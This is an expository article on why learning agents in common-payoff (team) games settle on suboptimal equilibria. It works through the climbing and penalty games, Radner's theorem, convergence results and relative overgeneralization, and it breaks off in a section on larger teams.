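# Why teams of agents with a shared reward miss their joint optimum, and what follows from assuming that teammates are optimal

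## Common-payoff games, their optimum and the two test games

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward as one another, whatever combination of actions they choose. For example, suppose two drivers meet head-on in a country without traffic rules. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass each other. Otherwise, both lose. This example comes from *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), which notes that common-payoff games are also called team games or pure coordination games. Researchers in artificial intelligence use these games to model teams of machines. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat) mentions groups of robots that transport objects together and the control of city traffic. Assistance games, which model a human with a robot helper, are also common-payoff games, according to *For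 Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), because the robot's payoff is the human's payoff, even if the robot still has to learn what that is.

Teams of competent players often miss the best available outcome in a common-payoff game, even though no player gains from a worse one. In *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, Wang and Sandholm warn that agents whose interests do not conflict may still fail to learn an optimal policy if the game has several equilibria (roughly, combinations of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice). Each player controls only its own choice, and how good that choice is depends on what the others choose.

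Common-payoff games belong to noncooperative game theory, even though the players all want the same thing, because the basic unit of analysis is the individual with its own beliefs and actions. Cooperative game theory, also called coalitional game theory, takes the group as its basic unit, and Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that it does not require the members' interests to agree.

Common-payoff games also differ from games of mixed motives, such as the prisoner's dilemma. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a version in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3. If each player instead receives the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only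 one defects and 2 when both defect. Cooperating is then better whatever the other does. A shared reward removes this conflict between individual and joint interests, so the failures that remain in common-payoff games have other causes.

### Optimum and equilibrium

Each player, or agent, has a set of actions, and all agents choose at the same time without seeing one another's choices. A joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take at one step. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing, either a single fixed action or a set of probabilities over actions. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent, and its value is the average reward it brings, with the reward for each joint action weighted by that action's probability.

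An optimum is a joint action or joint policy that gives the team the highest possible reward. Much of the literature uses the term "Pareto-optimal", which means that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. With a common payoff, the two terms mean the same thing. Randomising over joint actions cannot give a higher expected reward, since an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

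An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest reward, given what its teammates do. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent is playing a best reply, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

Every optimum of a common-payoff game is an equilibrium. If one agent could gain by deviating from the optimum on its own, every agent would gain, and the team's reward would exceed its maximum, which is impossible. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* credits this point to Marschak and Radner (1972) and calls it obvious.

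The converse is false, and Garrido-Merchán shows this with a game of two agents and two actions, 0 and 1. If both choose 1, the reward is some positive number K. If both choose 0, the reward is 0. If they differ, the reward is −P, where P is a penalty. When both play 0, neither gains by switching alone, because that lowers the reward from 0 to −P. Both playing 0 is therefore an equilibrium, and it falls short of the optimum by K, which can be arbitrarily large. The equilibrium holds even if both agents know all of this.

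A central planner who picks the whole joint action avoids this problem. The planner compares the payoffs of all the joint actions and takes the one with the largest. It can change both agents' choices at once, so it never has to pass through the penalty to get from 0 to K. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Craig Boutilier, 1996) extends the shared-reward model to tasks with many steps, which are ordinary single-agent decision problems for a planner who sees the full situation. Garrido-Merchán cautions that although the planner's problem has the same optimal value as the team's, solving it does not settle how separate agents each arrive at their own part of the joint action. If two joint actions tie for best, the planner can take either one, but separate agents need a common rule for breaking the tie, or they may each pick a part of a different optimum.

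Which of several equilibria the agents will reach, or should reach, is the question of equilibrium selection.

### The climbing game and the penalty game

Much of the research on this question uses two small matrices that Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced. Agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell. This is the climbing game:

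| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A cell is an equilibrium if no other number in its column is larger (agent 1 cannot improve) and no other number in its row is larger (agent 2 cannot improve). Two cells are equilibria: (a, a), worth 11, and (b, b), worth 7. (c, c) is not, because agent 1 could switch to b and raise the reward from 5 to 6. Neither is (b, c), because agent 2 could switch to b and raise the reward from 6 to 7. A third equilibrium uses random policies. Each agent plays a with probability 5/16 and c with probability 11/16, for an average reward of about 3.4. Writers who count two equilibria in this game mean the deterministic ones.

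The −30s make the game hard. An agent that plays a gets 11 if its teammate also plays a, but loses 30 if the teammate plays b. An agent that plays b can also lose 30. Action c never yields less than 0, but it is not part of either deterministic equilibrium.

The penalty game has an adjustable entry k, which is zero or negative:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | k |
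| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | k | 0 | 10 |

The penalty game has three deterministic equilibria. Two of them, (a, a) and (c, c), are optima worth 10, and (b, b) is worth 2. If one agent plays a and the other plays c, the team gets k. This is called miscoordination, because the agents choose actions that belong to different equilibria and earn less than either equilibrium would have given them. An agent can avoid any risk of k by playing b, but then it can never get more than 2. The climbing game has only one optimum, so a tie between equally good optima cannot explain why a team misses it.

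Both matrices are still used to test learning algorithms. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) runs them for 25 rounds at a time, with k set to 0, −25, −50, −75 and −100, and reports that the penalty game gets harder as k falls. Some papers arrange the payoffs differently. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prints the climbing game with rows and columns exchanged, and the benchmark paper also reverses the order of the rows. These changes only rename the agents and actions.

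### Learning the value of an action

An agent that could see the climbing matrix would spot the 11 at once. In most of the experiments the agents start without the matrix and find out what their actions are worth by taking them, which is reinforcement learning. The value of an action is the reward the agent can expect from it on average. Q-learning, the standard method, keeps an estimate Q(a) for each action a. After taking a and receiving reward r, the agent updates the estimate:

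Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ (r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far each new reward moves the estimate. With λ = 0.1, a reward of 10 raises an estimate of 4 to 4.6, and a reward of −30 in the next round lowers it to 1.14. The estimate behaves like a running average, and a single heavy penalty can undo the gains from several good rounds. For one agent in an environment that does not change, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and λ shrinks slowly enough.

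Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best. An agent that always chooses at random learns the values but collects little reward while doing so. More often, an agent favours actions with high estimates. Claus and Boutilier use the Boltzmann rule, which picks action a with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T). The choice is close to random when the "temperature" T is high, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the best estimate when T is low. The experimenter lowers T as learning goes on.

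Claus and Boutilier distinguish two ways to apply Q-learning with several agents. An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions, and either does not observe its teammates' actions or ignores them. A joint-action learner observes every agent's action after each round and learns a value for each joint action. Suppose two agents with two actions each get 10 when their actions match and 0 when they don't, and the learner's teammate chooses at random. An independent learner's two estimates will both drift towards 5, so they don't help it choose. A joint-action learner will end up with the full table of 10, 0, 0 and 10.

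Even with the full table, the joint-action learner needs a teammate model, a prediction of what its teammates will do, to choose an action. In Claus and Boutilier's version, the learner counts how often each teammate has taken each action and treats the frequencies as probabilities. It then scores each of its own actions by averaging the joint values, weighted by those probabilities. If the teammate has gone left in seven rounds out of ten, then in the matching game left scores 7 and right scores 3.

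Joint-action learners must learn many more values than independent learners. For seven agents with six actions each, Matignon and colleagues count 6⁷, or 279,936, values for joint-action learners and 42 for independent learners. Each joint-action learner must also recognise what the other agents did, which is often difficult for a robot with imperfect sensors. For these reasons, much of the field has stayed with independent learners.

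Either way, the convergence guarantee for a single agent no longer applies as it stands. Each agent's teammates are part of its environment, and that environment keeps changing because they are learning too. Treating teammates as a fixed part of the environment is exactly right while their policies are frozen, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, but not when all the agents learn at the same time.

Most tasks last longer than one step. A Markov game adds a set of states and a rule for the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action. A policy now specifies what to do in every state, and the agents maximise the sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The only change to the Q-learning update is that r is replaced by r plus γ times the best estimated value in the next state.

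Each state in this extension still has a payoff matrix. The entry for a joint action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. With γ = 0.9, a joint action that gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state with value 10 has an entry of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Any state of a long task can therefore contain a game like the climbing game.

When each agent sees only part of the state, the usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which each agent must act on its own observations. The optimum is the best the agents can do under that restriction, and it can be well below what a planner with everybody's information would achieve. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors, and each gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if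 both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals would average 6. If the penalty is −20, the best the two can do separately is to ignore their signals and always enter the same agreed door, for an average of 0. If the penalty is −2, they should follow the same 80% signals, and they average 5.36.

### What "my optimal action" refers to

The optimal action for an agent acting alone is the one with the highest expected reward. Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that this notion is no longer meaningful when other agents also choose, because the best action then depends on their choices. In the climbing game, agent 1's best reply is a if agent 2 plays a, and b if agent 2 plays b or c.

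It is tempting to answer that agent 1's optimal action is obviously a, its part of the only optimum. But a is worth 11 only alongside agent 2's a, and agent 2's reason for playing a is that agent 1 will. Write u for the common reward and a₁\*, a₂\* for the two "optimal actions". The definition then takes two lines:

a₁\* is an action a₁ that maximises u(a₁, a₂\*)

a₂\* is an action a₂ that maximises u(a₁\*, a₂)

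The solution to each line depends on the solution to the other. Both (a, a) and (b, b) satisfy the two lines, because together the lines define an equilibrium in fixed actions. An agent that reasons "I will do what is optimal, given that my teammate does what is optimal" can therefore still end up with the payoff of 7.

To rule it out, the agent must take "optimal" to mean the highest reward the team can get, and expect its teammate to interpret the word the same way and act on it. That would be enough in the climbing game but not in the penalty game, where a and c each belong to an optimum. Of the four ways to combine them, two give a reward of 10 and two give k.

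## Why best replies can settle below the optimum

Suppose the two agents in the climbing game know the whole matrix, see each other's actions and take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current action. They start at (c, c), which is worth 5. Agent 1 switches to b, which raises the reward to 6. Agent 2 then switches to b as well, which raises it to 7, and they stop there. Both know that (a, a) is worth 11, but an agent that moves to a alone lowers the reward from 7 to −30.

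Because the agents share one reward, every switch raises it for the whole team. They therefore never return to a joint action they have left, and with only nine cells they must eventually stop. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the reward by switching alone. This procedure is a hill climb that changes one agent's action at a time, so it cannot move from the 7 to the 11, which differ in both agents' actions.

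Action a is a best reply only to a. Alternating best replies therefore reach (a, a) only if the agent that moves second starts at a, which is true in three of the nine starting cells. The other six lead to (b, b).

Random policies don't help either if the agents move towards the optimum in small steps, because the average reward falls at first even when they move together. Suppose that at (b, b) both agents independently shift the same share s of their probability from b to a. The average reward becomes 7 − 74s + 78s². At s = 0.1 it is about 0.4, and it gets back above 7 only when both agents play a more than about 95% of the time.

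Whether an agent has a reason to move first depends on how far ahead it looks. If agent 2 always replies to agent 1's last action, agent 1 can play a, take the −30 once, and collect 11 in every later round. Compared with not moving, it loses 37 once and then gains 4 a round, so it recovers the loss within ten rounds. With discounting, the sacrifice is worthwhile if γ is above 37/41, or about 0.90. Claus and Boutilier discuss such sacrifices in the penalty game, noting that agents who discount the future heavily may not risk one and that working out when one is worthwhile can be intractable.

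The team loses much more reward if the teammate adapts slowly. Suppose agent 2 replies to the frequencies of agent 1's actions over all past rounds, and agent 1 has played action b in all 100 rounds so far. Agent 1 would then have to play action a for 328 rounds in a row before agent 2 switched to a. For most of those rounds agent 2 would play c, giving the team a reward of 0, and the team would need another 604 rounds at 11 to make up the loss.

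### Person-by-person optimality

Economists and control theorists found the same gap in team theory, which studies decision makers who share a goal but not all of their information. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner did the early work. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2018) sets out the theory's two notions of a good solution. It uses costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped. Let J be the team's expected reward when each agent follows some decision rule, a function from what the agent observes to what it does. A combination of rules is team-optimal if no other combination has a higher J. It is person-by-person optimal if no agent can raise J by changing only its own rule. Because the agents share a payoff, a person-by-person optimal combination is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

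Radner's theorem of 1962 gives conditions under which best replies cannot settle below the optimum. The reward must be differentiable, meaning it has no kinks, and concave in all the actions together, meaning the reward midway between two joint actions is never below the average of their rewards. Under some further conditions that keep the expected reward finite, a combination of rules is team-optimal if no agent can gain by slightly adjusting its own actions.

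The reason is easiest to see if we ignore the agents' private information. When the shared reward is a smooth function of the agents' actions, its slope in any direction is a weighted sum of its slopes along the individual agents' axes. If the slope is zero along every agent's axis, it is therefore zero in every direction, including those in which several agents change their actions at once. If the reward is also concave, a point where the slope is zero in every direction is a global maximum.

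Both conditions matter. Let two agents choose efforts x and y between 0 and 1, with the reward

R = 2 min(x, y) − max(x, y)

If both agents choose 0.4, the reward is 0.4. If agent 1 alone moves up to 0.5, the reward falls to 0.3, and if it alone moves down to 0.3, the reward falls to 0.2. Agent 2 is in the same position, so neither moves. Every point where x = y is an equilibrium for the same reason, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1, but only x = y = 1 is the optimum. R is concave, so it has no local maxima below the optimum. The agents get stuck because R has a crease along the line x = y. The reward rises along the crease, but an agent that moves alone can only step off it, which lowers the reward.

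A planner can find the optimum because it adjusts x and y together. R is the smaller of 2x − y and 2y − x, so the planner can maximise it by linear programming, the standard method for problems in which every relation is a straight line. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows by example how to find optimal team decision rules this way when the payoff consists of flat pieces.

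The reward R = xy is smooth but not concave, because it is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1) but only 0.25 halfway between. If both agents choose 0, neither can improve the reward alone, since anything times 0 is 0. So (0, 0) is an equilibrium, although the optimum is (1, 1). Matrix games with random policies are similar, because the average reward multiplies one agent's probabilities by the other's. This makes it smooth but in general not concave, so Radner's theorem does not apply to the climbing game.

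Later work relaxed some of the theorem's conditions. Krainak and colleagues, whose results Sanjari and Yüksel restate, relaxed one of the finiteness conditions. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) requires the curvature condition only for the expected cost given the agents' information, not for the cost in every circumstance. It still requires smoothness. All of these results concern static teams, in which no agent's action affects what another agent observes. Some multi-step problems reduce to static ones, but in most reinforcement learning tasks the agents constantly change what their teammates see.

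Person-by-person optimality also gets weaker as the team grows. Suppose the reward is the share of agents that work, and all thousand agents in a team are idle. One agent that starts working raises the reward by only 0.001, so universal idleness is an approximate equilibrium, even though its reward is 0 and the optimum is 1. Sanjari and Yüksel study the limit of infinitely many agents, where the objective is an average over agents and a change by any finite number of them does not move it at all. They warn that being close to a person-by-person optimum does not imply being close to the team optimum.

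### A landscape with two peaks

When actions are continuous, a standard test case is the "max of two quadratics" game. Tian, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective*, take it from earlier work by Wei and colleagues. Each of two agents picks a number between −10 and 10, a₁ and a₂, and both receive the larger of

f₁ = −0.8 [((a₁ + 5)/3)² + ((a₂ + 5)/3)²]

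f₂ = 10 − (a₁ − 5)² − (a₂ − 5)²

The first function is a broad, low hill that peaks at (−5, −5) with a reward of 0. The second is a steep, narrow hill that peaks at (5, 5) with a reward of 10, and a valley separates the two.

If both agents start at 0, f₁ is about −4.4 and f₂ is −40, so they are on the low hill. The gradient, which lists the slope of the reward along each agent's own axis, is about (−0.89, −0.89). Each agent can therefore raise the reward locally by lowering its number, and both move to −5. Large steps don't help, because agent 1's best reply to 0 over the whole range is −5, and agent 2's best reply to −5 is also −5. From (−5, −5), an agent that jumps to 5 alone lowers the reward to about −8.9.

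At the agents' starting point, the reward slopes upward away from the better peak at (5, 5). Along the line a₁ = a₂ towards that peak, the reward first falls from −4.4 to about −8.6, and it starts to rise only past a₁ = a₂ ≈ 1.95. Agents that follow the slope uphill reach the better peak from only about a fifth of the square of possible starting points.

On the creased surface, the agents fail only because they move separately. A single planner who checked the slope in every direction would find the way up at once. In the two-quadratics game, even a planner who controlled both numbers would reach the worse peak by following the gradient from (0, 0). Separate control adds a second obstacle. At (−5, −5), neither agent can improve the reward by moving alone, however far, while a planner who looked far enough could jump straight to (5, 5). The game combines both difficulties, which makes it a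 demanding test for learning algorithms, most of which follow gradients.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Several theorems show that agents in common-payoff games settle. Fictitious play is the oldest procedure they cover. Each agent predicts its teammates' actions from the frequencies of their past actions, as Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners do, and plays a best reply. Citing a 1996 paper by Monderer and Shapley, Claus and Boutilier report that fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in games with identical interests, provided that agents choose at random between equally good replies. In the climbing game, it follows the path of rewards 5, 6 and 7 with a delay. Starting from a record of (c, c), agent 1 moves to b at once. Agent 2 follows only when agent 1's record contains more than five times as many b's as c's, because until then c has the higher expected reward.

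Claus and Boutilier extended the claim to agents that have to learn the payoffs. Their theorem, which they support with an informal argument, is that the probability of playing some deterministic equilibrium approaches 1 for both independent learners and joint-action learners. The learning rates must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Each agent must keep trying every action, but the probability that it picks an action other than its current favourite must approach zero. In a run of about 2,500 rounds of the climbing game, their agents began at (c, c), moved to (b, c) and ended at (b, b).

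Fading exploration lets the agents settle, but it also makes a suboptimal equilibrium hard to leave. To move from (b, b) to the optimum, both agents would have to try a at about the same time, and often enough to notice the benefit, which becomes less likely as exploration fades. (Exploration also distorts the values that agents learn, which is a separate problem.) In the penalty game, joint-action learners may end up at the equilibrium worth 2 even though each has learned the full payoff table, including the joint action worth 10.

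Modern algorithms for larger tasks update the agents' policies in small steps. A trust-region method limits how far one update may move a policy, so that estimates made under the old policy remain approximately correct under the new one. If all agents update at once, each agent's update may be based on policies its teammates no longer use. HATRPO and HAPPO, two widely used algorithms, therefore update the agents one after another, and each agent takes into account the changes that earlier agents have made. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the work that introduced the two algorithms proves that the joint reward never falls from one update to the next and that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

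A team at (b, b) that changes one policy at a time and never accepts a lower average reward will stay at 7 permanently, even though a reward that never falls is usually good in training. Liu and colleagues work through a similar case in which two agents have three equilibria, worth 5, 10 and 20. Each agent starts with a probability of 0.6 on the worst equilibrium's action and 0.2 on each of the others, so at first they play the worst equilibrium 36% of the time and the best one 4% of the time. By exact calculation, HAPPO and MAPPO, a related algorithm, both converge to the reward of 5.

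Their own remedy is to reward the agents for staying unpredictable by adding α times the entropy of each agent's policy to the reward in the objective. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions, and α sets how much that counts. They prove that their method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent applies the Boltzmann rule, with α as the temperature, to the expected values of its actions given its teammates' policies, so no action's probability drops to zero. In the game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 20, their algorithm reached the 20 from the same unfavourable start.

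The theorem does not guarantee that outcome. Liu and colleagues define a quantal response equilibrium as a joint policy at which no agent can raise the new objective by changing its own policy alone, so a coordinated change might still raise it. With α = 1, the climbing game has one such equilibrium close to (a, a), worth almost 11. In another, agent 1 plays b more than 99% of the time, agent 2 plays b 73% and c 27% of the time, and the team averages about 6.7. Convergence to either one satisfies the theorem. Raising α makes matters worse in this game, because an agent that plays a gets the −30 more often when policies are more random. By α = 10, the equilibrium near (a, a) has disappeared. The inferior one survives, its policies growing more random as α rises.

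In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams*, Emmons and colleagues instead require agents in interchangeable roles to use the same policy. They show that if no small change to this common policy raises the reward, no agent can raise it by deviating alone, even to a completely different policy. The common policy can still fall well below the optimum, as in the penalty game. When both agents play b, the reward is 2, and it drops if both shift a little probability to a or c. So (b, b) is a local optimum covered by the theorem, even though the best possible reward is 10.

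Much of the theory published in 2026 is still about reaching an equilibrium. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves that its sequential method reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof bounds how much any one agent could gain by switching to any other policy, but does not consider two agents switching together. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026) bounds the "Nash gap", the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. Its assumptions keep the algorithm from stalling far from an equilibrium where the objective is nearly flat, but in the climbing game the Nash gap is zero at the equilibrium worth 7 as well as at the optimum worth 11.

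*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) studies a team with one central agent and many local agents. The central agent learns a best reply to the local agents' policy, then a representative local agent learns a best reply to the central agent's policy, and the two alternate until neither policy changes. This is the path of 5, 6 and 7 on a much larger scale. In a big team, an approximate equilibrium can also involve a large loss for the team even when each agent could gain very little by changing its policy alone, as with the thousand idle agents.

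### Guarantees against the optimum itself

Bounding the distance to the optimum requires either restricting the game or choosing actions differently. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) restricts the game by assuming that the reward is submodular, meaning that each contribution adds less the more the others have already contributed. Each agent in the paper's algorithm acts only on local information, but the paper bounds the gap between the algorithm's policies and an optimal joint policy that may use the whole team's history.

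Diminishing returns help because they rule out the structure of the climbing game, where action a is worth a great deal if the teammate also plays a but does damage if the teammate plays b. Agents can still settle below the optimum, though. Suppose two search robots score the total value of the fields they cover, counting each field once. Robot 1 can search field A, worth 10, or field B, worth 9. Robot 2 can search A or a small field C, worth 1. If robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes C, the team gets 11 and neither robot can improve the score by switching alone. The optimum is 19, with robot 1 on B and robot 2 on A. In coverage problems of this kind, every equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum, because each robot already contributes at least as much as it would add by switching to its part of the best plan. The climbing game has no such guarantee, and neither does the two-action game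 with the penalty −P, in which the agents can be stuck at 0 however large K is.

The other approach leaves the game unchanged and changes how agents evaluate their actions. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has two agents that each move along a line, one step at a time. The best outcome is for both to reach position 2 quickly and stay there, but if one of them strays to 1 or 3, they incur a penalty of −10. Position 4 is a worse equilibrium, but the penalty for straying from it is smaller. Agents that maximise average reward tend to gather at 4, while agents that give extra weight to good outcomes reach 2 more often.

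## How teammates' exploration makes the optimal action look bad

Agents that alternate best replies miss the optimum of the climbing game even though both know the whole payoff matrix. When agents have to learn the payoffs by trial and error, they often reject the optimal action before any sequence of best replies begins, because their teammates are still exploring.

An independent learner's value for an action is its average reward for that action, over whatever its teammates happened to do. At the start of learning, all agents choose more or less at random. If agent 2 plays each column of the climbing matrix a third of the time, agent 1's values settle at

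a: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33

b: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67

c: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

Matignon and colleagues give these figures for agent 1. Agent 2, which averages down the columns, gets −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c. Both agents learn to prefer c, which is not part of either deterministic equilibrium, and agent 1 ranks its optimal action last.

These estimates are correct. While agent 2 plays at random, action a loses 6.33 per round on average, and more data would confirm this. But the estimate is for action a with a random teammate, and the reward of 11 requires both agents to play a. When a learner prefers an action that does tolerably with many teammate actions over the one that does best with the right teammate action, researchers call it relative overgeneralization.

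In the penalty game, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 against a teammate who acts at random, and b averages 2/3, so a and c look worse than b when k is below −8. At k = −100, they average −30. Claus and Boutilier varied k from 0 to −100, with 100 trials for each setting, and found that agents reached one of the two optima less often as the penalty grew. At −100, they describe convergence to (b, b) as virtually certain. With a mild penalty, a lucky run of early rounds can still make a or c look better than b, and the agents then settle on an optimum.

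In Claus and Boutilier's run of the climbing game, the agents started at (c, c), the actions with the highest average rewards, then moved to (b, c) and finally to (b, b). Exploration also affects how long each stage lasts. Suppose each agent plays its favourite action except in a share e of rounds, when it picks one of the three actions uniformly at random. While agent 2 favours c, b is better than c for agent 1 only if agent 2's e is below 12%. Once agent 1 has moved to b, agent 2 follows only if agent 1's e is below about 8%. Each move therefore happens only after exploration has declined, but less exploration also means that the agents seldom try the better action. Claus and Boutilier add that the learning rate keeps falling during these delays, so the agents need more experience to correct their early estimates.

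### From coevolution to reinforcement learning

The term "relative overgeneralization" comes from evolutionary computing. A cooperative coevolutionary algorithm splits a problem into parts, evolves a separate population of candidate solutions for each part, and scores each candidate by how well it works with candidates from the other populations. *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Wiegand, 2003) defined relative overgeneralization as the attraction of populations to regions where many strategies perform well relative to their partners. These algorithms tend to end up on a broad, low peak even when a narrow one nearby is much higher.

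Wiegand argues that this would happen even with perfect information, infinite populations and no randomness. In his model, each candidate meets the whole of the other population and receives the average payoff, and its share of its own population then grows or shrinks in proportion to that average. To apply the model to the climbing game, we add 30 to every payoff so that none is negative. Starting from equal shares, a drops from 33% to 30% of the first population in one generation and c rises to 40%. Action c then takes over both populations, b displaces c, and they finish at (b, b). Claus and Boutilier's learners took the same route, but nobody in the model explores or misjudges anything, so averaging over a mixed group of partners is enough to produce it.

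The draft *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* calls the candidates that win under this scoring "jacks-of-all-trades", a term it credits to Wiegand. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Panait and Luke describe the same tendency as a pull towards balance, in which agents adapt to the partners they have, including very poor ones, when they should adapt to the best partners they could have.

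*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) gives a version of the definition for reinforcement learning, in which agents prefer a suboptimal equilibrium to an optimal one because each agent's action in the suboptimal one is the better choice against arbitrary teammate actions. The penalty game fits this definition when k is below −8. The climbing game fits it only for agent 1, since agent 2's average reward is lower for b than for a. In that game, c draws both agents away from the optimum, and best replies then take them from c to b.

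### What an agent has to believe about its teammate

Suppose agent 1 is sure that agent 2 will play either a or b, and puts probability p on a. Then the expected reward for playing a is 11p − 30(1 − p) = 41p − 30, while c is worth 0 either way. So a is a best reply only if p is at least 30/41, about 73%. If p is below about 19%, b is the best reply. Between those two figures, agent 1's best reply is c, even though it is sure that agent 2 won't play c.

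If agent 2 plays only a or c, a needs a probability of just 5/16, about 31%. In general, a is at least as good as c if

P(a) ≥ (5 + 25 P(b)) / 16

so every percentage point that agent 2 puts on b raises the required probability of a by about 1.6 points. Exploration is costly for this reason. A teammate that usually plays a but sometimes tries b does far more damage to a's value than one that sometimes tries c.

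Joint-action learners have the same problem. They learn that (a, a) yields 11 no matter how often (a, b) yields −30, but when they choose an action, they weight these values by how often the teammate has played each action. If agent 2 has so far played each action equally often, a joint-action learner scores a at −6.33 and c at 1.67, exactly as an independent learner does.

In a simple matching game with rewards of 10 or 0, Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat sooner than independent learners. They attribute the small difference to how the agents choose actions, since the expected values that joint-action learners compute are roughly the averages that independent learners learn directly. Panait and Luke call it disturbing that agents fail even when they can see everyone's actions, because agents in practice usually know less.

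Beliefs built on a long record are also slow to change, which is why one agent alone may need hundreds of rounds to get its teammate to switch to a. Claus and Boutilier say that basing beliefs only on recent rounds was of considerable practical value in early experiments. A shorter memory lets agents drop old beliefs faster, but it does not help while play in the recent rounds is random.

### Shadowed equilibria and alter-exploration

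Matignon and colleagues divide the coordination problem of independent learners into five factors. One is the choice between several equally good optima. Two others, shadowed equilibria and alter-exploration, describe how relative overgeneralization arises.

A joint action shadows an equilibrium if the worst reward that can follow when a single agent deviates is lower for the equilibrium than for that joint action. In the climbing game, a single agent's deviation from (a, a) or (b, b) can yield a reward of -30, but a single agent's deviation from (c, c) never yields less than 0. So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself.

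This test looks at the worst case, but a learner's values are averages, so the two can disagree. In the penalty game, (b, b) shadows both optima whenever k is below 0, yet against a random teammate, action a has a higher average than action b until k drops below −8. Shadowing therefore shows that learners may avoid an optimum, but whether they do depends on how often their teammates deviate.

Alter-exploration, the noise that one agent's exploration adds to the others' rewards, can break up an optimum that the team has already found. In the penalty game with k = −100, if both agents have settled on a but agent 2 picks at random in 30% of rounds, agent 2 plays a 80% of the time and b and c 10% each. Agent 1's value for a is then 8 − 10 = −2, and its value for b is 0.2. Agent 1 moves to b, and agent 2 soon has good reason to do the same. Matignon and colleagues call this a vicious circle, because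 the agents adapt to one another's experiments as if these were changes of policy. With this penalty, the optimum survives only if exploration stays below about 25%. In the climbing game it survives up to about 52%, where agent 2 starts to prefer c. Modest exploration therefore does no harm in that game once both agents favour a, but getting them to favour it is difficult.

Panait and Luke describe a remedy by Brafman and Tennenholtz in which the agents agree on a phase of joint exploration and then all switch to the best behaviour they have found. This requires them to coordinate their learning in advance.

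The remaining two factors, non-stationarity and random rewards, also make learning harder, but neither is needed for relative overgeneralization. Non-stationarity means that teammates change their policies, which makes earlier learned values outdated. If an agent has learned that "left" is worth 10 in a matching game and its teammate switches to the right, that value is now wrong, but the agent can correct it by relearning. Relative overgeneralization occurs even if the teammate's policy never changes. If the teammate always plays uniformly at random, agent 1 gets the same −6.33 even after relearning.

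The game itself can also make rewards random. Matignon and colleagues use Kapetanakis and Kudenko's variant of the climbing game, in which (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average reward for (b, b) is still 7, so (a, a) is still optimal, but an agent that tries b may now receive 14, which is more than a can ever give. An independent learner should average out bad luck, disregard a teammate's experiment and adapt to a teammate's change of policy, but it cannot tell which of these caused a disappointing reward.

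### Larger teams

The chance that at least one agent is exploring at any given moment grows with the number of agents. If each of n agents explores independently with probability e, this chance, which Matignon and colleagues call global exploration, is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.1 it is 19% for two agents, 41% for five and 88% for twenty.

Consider an agent that can either go ahead with a joint task or call it off for a certain reward of 2. If it goes ahead, the team gets 10 if all n − 1 teammates play their part and −10 if any of them does not. Suppose that the teammates fail to play their part only when they explore. They then all succeed with probability q = (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹, and going ahead is worth 20q − 10, which exceeds 2 only if q is above 0.6. With e = 0.1:

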